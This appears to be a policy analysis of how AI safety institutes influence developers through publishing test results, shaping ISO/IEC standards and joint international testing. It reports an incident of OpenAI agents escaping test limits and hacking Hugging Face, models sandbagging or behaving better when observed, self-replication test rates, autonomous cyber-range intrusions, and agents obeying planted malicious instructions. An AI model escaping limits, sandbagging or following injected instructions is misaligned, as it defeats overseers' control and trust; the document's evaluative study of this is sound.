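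Johnson has a partial answer to this. The evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. The effect was much larger where unions were strong, and also larger where local newspapers were healthy. The American Economic Association warned in its summary of the study that the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the policy. Publicity seems to have worked because it reached people who could make trouble for the employer.

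People at risk from an AI-assisted pandemic don't work for the developer and have no union. The closest equivalent to a unionized workforce is probably the developers' own researchers, who are expensive to replace and often worried about the technology. If so, an institute that wants to put pressure on a developer should write partly for the developer's staff. These researchers also have the expertise to tell whether the developer has actually fixed a problem.

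### The Zero Energy test

UK AISI issued its strongest published warning so far on 1 December 2026. It involved Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network that testers let a model attack) that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, helped review the design.

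Each model began on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. The testers told it to take administrative control of the research systems and gave it no other help. Earlier test networks had contained a weak path for the model to find, but this one had none. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

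AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. The institute was founded to minimise surprise, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, candidly admitted that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The institute also published the reasons to discount the result, which Zorz (2026) lists in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team was watching, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, which is unusual today. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines already inside the network and skip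 part of the attack.

The test is strong evidence that these models can carry out original attacks without human help, since they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. It is weaker evidence about how they would perform against a bank whose staff respond to alarms. A security manager can make that distinction only because the institute published its mistakes along with its results.

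The same day, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which turned the technical finding into official advice to every organisation in the country. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and installing security updates within hours. Same-day advice is about as fast as this route can work, and it was possible because the agency had been involved since the design stage.

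It is too early to know whether anyone has patched faster as a result. The nearest precedent is a warning in June 2026 from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, and that there had been no comparable rise in attacks. That is encouraging, but AI tools that find flaws would have led to more patches even without a warning. Attacks also rose later. On 30 November Burnham said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, The Straits Times reported.

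The effect on OpenAI is harder to find. The company has its own danger threshold, "Critical", for models that can attack well-defended systems without human help. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, two weeks before the institute published, and had said even before releasing the first Astra model that it could not rule out a Critical rating. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the launch, so its results may have informed OpenAI's decision, but that would be an effect of sharing the results privately rather than of publishing them.

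Publication added confirmation from a government laboratory, which had nothing to sell. A developer that calls its own model dangerously capable is also advertising it, so a hospital's finance director might reasonably discount the claim. The same statement from a government laboratory is more useful to a security manager asking that director for money.

Something similar seems to have happened in April, when the institute reported on Claude Mythos Preview. That month two ministers wrote to business leaders about the changing threat (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). Liz Kendall also said the evaluation had made other countries keen to learn from the institute (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). But Anthropic's own news about the model was alarming enough to explain much of the reaction. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate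 AI at the model level*, recalls the Chancellor telling banks to prepare for a major security event after Mythos had found thousands of new vulnerabilities.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

In its letter of 29 November 2026, UK AISI tested whether a finding could persuade the Prime Minister to act. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" about its central warning, that AI could advance beyond human control. It added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

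Shortly before Burnham took office in July, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. By the end of November, AI was at the top of his plans for the G20.

This can't be credited to the letter alone. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and Burnham thought that AI had assisted it. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. In September more than 70 MPs and peers had asked him to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. With so many pressures at once, the most one can say is that the letter gave Burnham a respectable technical basis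 for something he may already have wanted to do.

The Prime Minister's Office set out four aims for an international agreement: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check them, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors. It also gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The announcement mentioned another £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, but that money and the proposal to let the government inspect AI companies both came from a Budget that preceded the letter.

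None of this yet penalises developers. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but the government had not introduced it. When an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through the institute were enough, the minister pointed to rules that apply where people use AI and to new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief. The letter may have raised the chance that Parliament will one day penalise unsafe developers. Companies that expect this will act a little earlier, but a G20 agreement in late 2027 is far off for a company deciding about a launch next month.

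The public also read the letter only because Burnham, who agreed with it, asked the institute to publish it. A minister who disliked such a letter could have kept it private, and an institute inside government has no obvious way to publish it anyway. It can publish general material, as AISI did the same day with its *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI, but in practice the Prime Minister decides whether the public sees a warning addressed to him.

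Parliament could be a second outlet, since MPs can embarrass a government that ignores its own experts, but it has not worked very well as one. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September letter from the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after a widely reported incident in which OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Three days later, the Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) complained to de Zoete that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. An institute that wants others to act on its findings should probably answer MPs' letters more quickly.

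### Reports that name nobody

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. It found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. Success on tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. People without scientific training who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

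Ministers and civil servants can use trends like these to decide how quickly they need to act. Customers can do much less with them, because the AI Security Institute chose not to compare specific models or developers. For two models released six months apart, for instance, it found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one's safeguards as the other's. A hospital choosing between suppliers would want to know about that difference, but could use it only if the models were named. Publishing a finding also hardly changes a company's chance of being penalised if the company isn't named.

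It is hard to identify anyone who acted differently because of the report. It may have influenced how officials thought, but there is rarely evidence of that kind of influence. Its figures also went out of date quickly. The institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. It warned that it might be underestimating what models could do, and within a year they were solving Zero Energy.

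The *International AI Safety Report* has a wider readership and discusses particular companies even less. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and UK AISI provides its secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. They summarise the evidence on risks and, by design, recommend no policies.

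That restraint probably explains why countries with very different views of regulation could take part. It also leaves every decision to the reader. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 to inform a summit in Paris the following month. Governments there produced a statement with little about catastrophic risk, which Britain and the United States declined to sign. A shared account of the facts can still help small countries that have no testers of their own, and it makes it harder for any minister to claim they were not warned. But the report doesn't seem to have led to a change in any model or law.

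### Naming Chinese models

CAISI has been much more willing to name developers when they are Chinese. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted where they would find them.

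CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission for any of this, since anyone can download the models. It published specific, comparable and unflattering results about a named developer, which is what the theory of pressure requires.

There is no clear public sign that DeepSeek changed a model in response to CAISI's evaluation. The company had little to fear from an American agency, and it could not have recalled the copies that people had already downloaded. The more likely audience was American customers and officials, who could avoid the models or add their own protections. But even they had reason to be cautious about the findings, because the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Readers in other countries might also wonder whether CAISI would publish an equally damaging comparison of two American companies, so even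 sound measurements can persuade few people outside the United States.

The contrast with the *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows a problem with relying on publication. Institutes need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, and they are discreet about the developers that cooperate. They can be blunt about developers that publish their models openly, but publicity influences those companies less.

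### Reasons to hold back

Publication may spread dangerous knowledge. An institute can limit this risk by publishing a result without the method, and UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks for this reason. But an attacker still learns from the result alone that an attack is feasible, which model to use and roughly what it will cost.

Publishing a warning can help attackers, and how much this matters depends on whether defenders can use the warning too. In cybersecurity they can, because they can fix the vulnerability, and OpenAI had already announced the Astra models' abilities anyway. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, so a warning helps least where organisations are slow to respond. In biology, nobody can quickly make people immune to a pathogen. An institute that found a model giving real help with a pathogen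 would do better to tell the developer and the security services, and to publish little beyond the fact that it had found a serious problem.

Another difficulty is that models may behave differently when tested. A model might recognise the test and act more safely than it would in use, or it might deliberately perform below its ability, which is called sandbagging. In 2025, UK AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but it had no evidence at the time that they did so without being told.

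The objection weakens some findings more than others. A model that breaks into Zero Energy must be able to do so, because it could not fake that result. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is less informative, because a model can fail on purpose. The objection applies most strongly to tests of what a model *chooses* to do, because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being observed. Institutes can therefore publish alarming findings about ability with some confidence, but they need to take much more care with reassuring findings, particularly because developers will be glad to quote them.

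The last objection is that companies may restrict what an institute can publish. An institute that depends on them for early access to models may agree to show them its report before publication, leave out names or publish nothing. It can partly avoid these restrictions by testing models after release, when it needs nobody's permission. It can also publish the names of developers that refuse early access, which takes little effort and attracted a party leader's attention in September.

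An institute would do better still to agree on the terms of publication before testing starts. A developer that doesn't yet know how its model will perform has less reason to oppose publication than one that has just read a bad result. The institute could ask every developer to accept the same terms, with a fixed period for repairs before it publishes findings that name the developer. Security researchers have long used similar deadlines for software flaws. Some developers might refuse to be tested on those terms, and the institute would have to decide whether keeping the terms was worth losing access to their models.

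## Shaping international technical standards

Technical standards set out an agreed way of doing something, such as testing software or auditing a company. A developer can turn down one institute's terms for testing or publication, but it would find it harder to turn down a test method that dozens of countries had agreed on and that its customers already asked for. A country with no frontier developer of its own can help write these standards.

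That makes standards attractive to middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their case has four premises:

1. Each country's standards body has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry.
2. Few delegations know much about frontier AI, so one that does will stand out.
3. The editor of a draft has unusual influence over the text.
4. Developers follow a standard once countries have adopted it, and following it makes a catastrophe less likely.

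The first three are fairly well supported, although other agencies have done most of the work that safety institutes might have done. The fourth is much weaker, because the published standards mostly describe how to manage and test AI and contain little about how dangerous a model may be.

### From proposal to publication

The main forum for AI standards is the committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), set it up in 2018. Their members are national bodies such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). The committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 voting countries, 26 observing countries and more than 800 experts.

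Each country has one seat, so a safety institute can't join in its own right. It can advise its national body or ask that body to nominate one of its staff to a working group, as Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, explains. A standard then goes through five steps:

1. A country or working group submits a proposal with an outline and a named editor. National bodies vote on it for twelve weeks. Under ISO's rules, two-thirds of those voting have to approve, and in a committee of this size at least five countries have to promise experts.
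2. The editor and a working group write drafts, usually over many months of video calls.
3. National bodies comment on a committee draft, and the group answers every comment.
4. National bodies vote on the final text. An international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the committee members voting, and no more than a quarter of all the votes may be against it. A technical specification, a lighter document for fields that are still changing, needs only the two-thirds.
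5. ISO edits the text, publishes it and sells it.

Standards projects usually get two or three years, and many overrun. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record that at one meeting in October 2024 the committee moved three projects to a 36-month timetable and gave two others nine more months. Britain objected to two of the five delays. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation should manage its use of AI. It was published in December 2023, a little over three years after the project's approval.

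Most of the experts are volunteers whose employers pay for their time. That favours large companies and governments that treat standards as industrial policy.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

ISO standards are voluntary when published, but they can become binding, or close to it, in several ways.

A legislature can cite a technical standard in law. The European Union does this most systematically. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, regulators presume that the company meets the matching requirements of the AI Act. American states have used softer versions. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish how they take national and international standards into account, but doesn't specify which standards to use.

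Buyers can write a standard into their contracts without waiting for a legislature. A bank might require its AI supplier to hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. In July 2025 SC 42 added a standard for the auditors who issue those certificates, which gives buyers some assurance that certificates from different auditors mean roughly the same thing.

Courts can also use a standard that no government has adopted. After an accident, a judge may ask whether the developer took reasonable care, and the injured party can compare the developer's conduct with a published standard. Compliance helps the defence but doesn't settle the case, because a judge can decide that a whole industry was careless. This route is weaker for catastrophic risk because it relies on developers' fear of paying damages, and no company could pay for the harm caused by a pandemic.

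World trade rules give international standards further weight. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires countries to base their technical rules for products on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. Rules that are based on such standards and serve a purpose such as safety are presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though other countries can try to prove otherwise. This could protect a small state from an American complaint that its AI rules discriminate against American companies. But the agreement covers only goods, and a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service.

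### Votes, headcount and editors

Countries have an equal vote when SC 42 decides whether to send a proposal to a ballot, so a large AI industry does not give a country a veto. In October 2024, SC 42 sent a proposal with a Chinese editor to a ballot although the United States and Britain objected. It did the same with an Indian-edited proposal on the output of generative AI, which Australia and Germany also opposed.

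Experts write most of a standard's text before anyone votes on it, and a country can send many experts, so ballots matter less than they seem to. *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (王 and 曹, 2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, says that China has nearly 400 registered experts in ISO and IEC work on AI, who hold 155 registrations in SC 42 and sit in all its working groups. Even if each registration is a different person, that is only about a fifth of the experts the committee counted a year earlier, but few countries could match it. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that China has led 29 general standards and 49 for particular industries.

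A middle power can't send as many experts as larger countries, so it has to choose influential posts, such as editor of a standard. The editor writes the first text, decides how to organise it and proposes an answer to each comment. Other experts can overrule the editor, but only if they notice a problem and care enough to argue. In October 2024 the committee reappointed people to 27 editing posts. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada held 13 of them, while the United States and China together held four. This list doesn't cover every project, but it suggests that middle powers already hold the posts they need for this strategy.

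Ireland is perhaps the best example. It has no AI safety institute, yet Irish experts lead two of the committee's five main working groups, including the one on trustworthiness. A country can evidently gain influence here by sending capable people for years, even if it does not test frontier models.

An institute could add knowledge of those models. Fort writes that most members of SC 42 lack deep technical expertise in AI compared with the institutes, because they are general standards organisations that consult whoever is available in their own countries. She also found in 2024 that the institutes had largely stayed out of the process, and that most of them would need a wider mandate to join it. An editor who gives half their time for four years uses two person-years, which is very little for a body the size of UK AISI. It may be harder to find someone who can break a new model's safeguards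 but would prefer to work on defining terms such as "test level".

### Fort's three models

Fort compares three groupings in which institutes might write standards, without assuming that SC 42 is the best place for this work. She rates each grouping for responsiveness (how quickly it can write and revise standards), legitimacy (how widely others will trust the result) and expertise.

| Model | Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
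|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Seoul Declaration signatories | Ten countries and the EU, which signed a declaration on AI safety in May 2024 | High | Low | High |
| 2. The US and China | Those two, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| 3. Globally inclusive | The members of SC 42, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low |

In the first model, institutes from broadly aligned countries agree on standards among themselves and may later submit them to SC 42. Fort thinks this suits safety thresholds for frontier models, because the countries have similar values and views of acceptable risk. China and other countries left out might reject the results. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) repeats her view that institutes could work faster than ISO and IEC but would look less legitimate as standard-setters.

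The second model would produce standards that build trust between the two leading AI powers, such as plans for responding to incidents. Fort hoped that the Paris summit of February 2025 might supply the political backing, but Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement, which suggests the model was still a long way off. The third model is the easiest to set up because SC 42 already exists, and Fort thinks it suits standards for shared vocabulary and technical compatibility.

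The ratings are Fort's own judgements, and her "legitimacy" combines two kinds of support that don't always go together for catastrophic risk. Support from 49 countries matters if the aim is for buyers and courts everywhere to accept a standard. If the aim is to change how a few companies train their most dangerous models, support from the United States and China matters most, and the approval of forty other countries adds much less. The second model then deserves a higher score than Fort gives it, though it is also the hardest to bring about. The closest thing to the first model so far is a guidance document from the Network, the international group of institutes.

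### What five countries have contributed

All five middle powers have done substantial work in SC 42 since 2024. The table lists the projects that come closest to safety.

| Project | Subject | Country and lead | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | South Korea: Jeon Jong Hong, a state researcher | Published November 2025 |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | South Korea: Jeon again | Registered April 2025, due December 2027 |
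| TS 42119-8 | Testing text-based generative AI | Singapore: two government agencies | Registered September 2025, working draft in mid-2026 |
| 24970 | Logging what AI systems do | UK: Adam Leon Smith, for BSI | In development in October 2024 |
| 42105 | Human oversight of AI | Japan: Takashi Egawa | In development in October 2024 |
| 25059 | Quality models for AI systems | Canada: Olivier Blais | European vote on the draft closed March 2026 |

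No public record shows a safety institute leading the work on any of these standards. Institute staff may well have helped without being identified, because committee documents usually list an editor's country but not their employer. Where the lead agency is known, it is not a safety institute.

Singapore's project is the clearest case. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes a standard for benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The draft builds on testing tools that IMDA, the country's media and telecoms regulator, had already built for domestic use. The announcement mentions Singapore's safety institute only as part of the country's wider commitment to trusted AI. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, a German catalogue entry, dates the project to 12 September 2025, and ANSI's *ISO IEC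 ITU coordination* gives it a 24-month timetable, so the standard should be ready around September 2027 if it stays on schedule.

South Korea's case is less clear. ETRI, the state electronics research institute that led both Korean projects, also houses the country's AI safety institute. But Jeon works in ETRI's standards section, and the testing project began years before the safety institute opened in November 2024. Much of the project's funding came from research on AI in medical devices under the food and drug ministry. The project produced a general testing standard that can be used for frontier models but was not designed specifically for them.

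Japan's safety institute has had some influence on a proposed standard without taking part in the drafting. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, which gives the text of Singapore's proposal, cites the Japanese institute's guide to red teaming as an example of current practice. It also cites the joint tests that several institutes ran in November 2024 and February 2025, and UK AISI's Inspect software. The most realistic way for a busy institute to contribute is probably to publish a method that works and let others turn it into a standard.

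Britain made its quickest contribution through the European standards body ETSI, not SC 42. The government published a code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and by April ETSI had turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223. The science ministry and the NCSC did that work. UK AISI may become more active now that the Prime Minister has given it a role in his G20 plans.

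### One standard and four generations of models

TS 42119-2, the Korean overview of testing, is an example of this timetable. SC 42 and its sister committee on software were already discussing a proposal on testing AI in spring 2021 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831* dates the formal proposal to 7 January 2022, under an earlier number. By October 2024, SC 42 had put the work into a new series on testing AI, under its present number.

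The final vote ran from 9 June to 4 August 2025, according to the draft's cover (ISO/IEC, 2025). The Serbian catalogue entry *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* (ISS) lists the text as entering the publication stage the next day. It was published on 3 November, three years and ten months after it was proposed. ETRI puts the total work at more than five years.

When the project entered the catalogue, OpenAI's main model was GPT-3, ChatGPT did not exist, and Anthropic had not released a model. By the time the standard came out, OpenAI had released four generations of models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, its first reasoning models and GPT-5), and Anthropic had released four numbered generations of Claude. GPT-5 arrived two days after the text entered the publication stage, and GPT-6 followed within a year.

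This project was not unusually slow. SC 42 agreed in April 2022 to ballot a companion document on verifying AI systems, and ISS's *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3.2* lists that document as a second final draft in February 2026.

The delay did less damage than one would expect from the dates, because the text is so general. ISO (2025) describes it as a 34-page guide to applying an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. Its advice is to identify risks and choose tests accordingly, which applies to GPT-6 as much as it did to GPT-3. More specific advice about either model would have gone out of date.

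Standards may be able to stay current by citing outside benchmarks, which their owners can update in weeks without changing the standard. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, reports that TS 42119-2 and another standard in the series now cite its benchmarks. This took about a year from October 2024, when SC 42 made MLCommons a formal partner. An institute could try to get its own tests cited in the same way, but the standard would need to cite the latest version rather than a fixed one.

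### A faster American framework and a slower European one

NIST developed its AI Risk Management Framework more quickly. Congress told it to write a voluntary framework, and NIST asked for comments in July 2021 and published the first version in January 2023. The framework sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: "govern" (responsibilities and culture), "map" (the setting and its risks), "measure" (testing) and "manage" (the response). Like NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework, it is free to download.

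NIST could write its framework faster than ISO could write a standard because it consulted widely but did not need the votes of 49 countries. The framework has since gained some legal force. A Texas law in effect since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it finds a violation through its own review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a comparable framework. But one government can change NIST's framework more easily than an ISO standard. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

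Europe tried to attach standards to a law with fixed dates, and the standards were late. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support the AI Act by the end of April 2025. iTeh's *prEN 18282* lists August 2025 as the due date for sending the cybersecurity draft out for national comment, but the committee sent it out only in May 2026. It lists publication for January 2027, and iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, the European version of the Canadian-edited standard, lists publication for July 2027.

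The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. One of the Commission's main reasons for proposing a delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A government that ties its law to a standard therefore lets the standards committee influence when the law takes effect, and a company that wants a delay has an incentive to keep commenting on drafts.

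### Do the standards set any limits?

Developers do follow some of the standards that SC 42 adopts. Anthropic, for example, obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. The fourth premise also requires that following these standards lowers catastrophic risk, which is harder to show. A standard would do so most directly by setting a limit. For example, it could prohibit developers from releasing a model that gives more than a set level of help with biological weapons, or require that a model's safeguards take at least a set amount of effort to defeat.

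None of SC 42's published standards appears to do this. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have policies, assign responsibilities and review its risks, but a company can meet these requirements while building a very dangerous model. Its companion standard gives guidance on conducting impact assessments. TS 42119-2 covers how to choose tests but leaves others to set the pass mark. According to the AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — Quality evaluation guidelines for AI systems*, the committee's guidelines on evaluating quality don't state exact metrics and thresholds.

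The projects under way will do little to change this. Singapore's proposal excludes quantitative details such as a minimum number of test prompts, and ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* describes the Korean red-teaming standard as guidance on method. In the committee's 2025 plan, one working group lists a "potential AGI related topic" for five or more years ahead. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) NIST's framework also lets organisations decide how much risk they will tolerate.

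Companies set most of the existing limits themselves. OpenAI, for example, wrote the "Critical" threshold that it applied to GPT-6.2 Astra. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can use until harmonised standards arrive, directly covers catastrophic risks, but companies that follow it also define which levels of risk they will accept.

Process standards may still help indirectly. Two institutes can't agree that a model is over a limit until they agree on how to measure it, so a shared method for red teaming could be a necessary first step. Logging, the subject of the British-edited project, would help investigators work out what an AI agent had done after it escaped its operators' control. These benefits depend on someone later setting the limit or reading the logs. There is also a risk that customers who see an ISO certificate will assume somebody has checked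 the model for dangerous abilities, even though the auditor checked only the company's paperwork.

An institute that wants standards to address catastrophic risk would therefore have to supply the missing numbers, and it has unusually good data for this. UK AISI has measured how long experts need to get past different models' safeguards, and a standard could set a minimum time based on such measurements. It is doubtful that 49 countries would agree on the figure, which is presumably why Fort gives the smaller group the job of setting thresholds.

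### Who holds the pen

Critics object that industry supplies most of the people who write these documents, and that companies will not draft rules that hurt them. Fort describes standards bodies in general as led by industry and warns that national bodies with little AI expertise can end up repeating what domestic companies tell them. There is no good public count of how many of SC 42's experts work for companies, but examples are easy to find. SC 42's form for the Indian-edited proposal on generative AI, which four countries opposed, names a project leader with an email address at the engineering company ABB. The co-editor of TS 42119-2 is technical director of a software-testing company that began as an ETRI start-up and stands to gain if more customers need tests.

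Supporters of industry involvement in standards usually argue that companies know what is practicable. A standard that engineers can't apply will go unread, and developers are more likely to follow one they helped to write. National bodies also vote on the result, so companies can't publish whatever they like. These are reasonable grounds for including industry, but it's still unclear who would argue for a costly requirement that every participating company would rather avoid.

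Fort argues that safety institutes should become the main advisers on AI to their national standards bodies. They have technical knowledge, no product to sell and no need for the royalties that ISO and IEC earn from standards. They are not entirely independent, though, because they rely on developers for early access to models. One or two officials would also be a small minority among hundreds of company experts, so the institutes would do best to concentrate on a few drafts. The Korean text on red teaming is an obvious candidate, because it covers the institutes' own speciality and its editor doesn't expect to finish before December 2027.

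## Joint work with partner institutes and who sets its agenda

Institutes can test models in the same way without waiting for 49 countries to vote. Ten members already work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

A small institute might lower risk through the Network in two ways. It could influence the agenda by getting its own concerns, such as its languages or the frauds common in its country, into tests that larger members run. If it lacks legal powers, it could also refer a finding to a partner that has them, such as the EU AI Office. There is decent evidence of agenda-setting, though mostly from Singapore's work. There seems to be no public case of a referral that led anyone to use a legal power.

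### Ten members and a new name

The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They adopted the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a renewed focus on the science of measuring AI. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names, so the new name probably suited them.

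The Network meets alongside large AI research conferences, most recently in Seoul in July 2026, so academics and company researchers can easily take part. Two or three members lead each joint test, and the others translate, check answers or run variations. Members also publish advice under their own names. For example, Canada's institute has written about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to test first when money is short.

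India is not a member of the Network, although it has had an institute since 2025 and the Network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. China is not a member either. Germany and Italy signed the 2024 Seoul agreement that led to the Network, according to CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, but they aren't members in their own right.

China's absence matters most for catastrophic risk, because Chinese developers make the best open-weight models. Members can download and test those models without asking, but if they find something alarming, they have no Chinese counterpart to contact through the Network.

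### The three joint exercises

For agenda-setting to reduce catastrophic risk, three things have to be true:

1. A small member can choose a question, and doesn't only supply labour for someone else's.
2. The larger members would not have asked that question anyway.
3. Somebody acts on the answer in a way that makes very large harm less likely.

The Network has published three joint exercises that bear on this.

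The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024 to find out whether three governments testing the same model would get the same score. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on school maths problems and on a reading test in which some questions have no answer. Both tests were too easy to reveal anything new about the model. The institutes got different scores at first.

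On the maths test, Singapore's score was 89.9 per cent, and the other two scores were higher by about five points or more. The teams compared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. After corrections, the scores were 96.2 per cent for Singapore, 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). On the reading test, the American score was more than nine points above the British one, largely because the American testers had put more work into their instructions to the model. The US institute also tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English.

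If careful teams can get scores nine points apart on a reading test, an institute has to share its method as well as the score when it tells a partner that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise and published the results in February 2025. It covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test the models' safeguards on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests, an AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

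Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, by up to 10 or 15 per cent. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Kiswahili, Telugu and three other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. An automated grader could easily count such an answer as a refusal, which is a good argument for including people who can read the language.

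Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests on Mistral Large, using one public benchmark and one that France had developed. Japan and South Korea translated the tasks to find out whether the model hacked better or worse in another language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports lessons about method from this work but warns against treating the tests as a judgment on whether any system is safe.

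The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use tools such as email and file search to carry out tasks. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led on cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the testers gave two unnamed models about 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others had a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent had to read, and others were innocent requests that were easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

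*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, in some cases, by being unable to complete it. The AI graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

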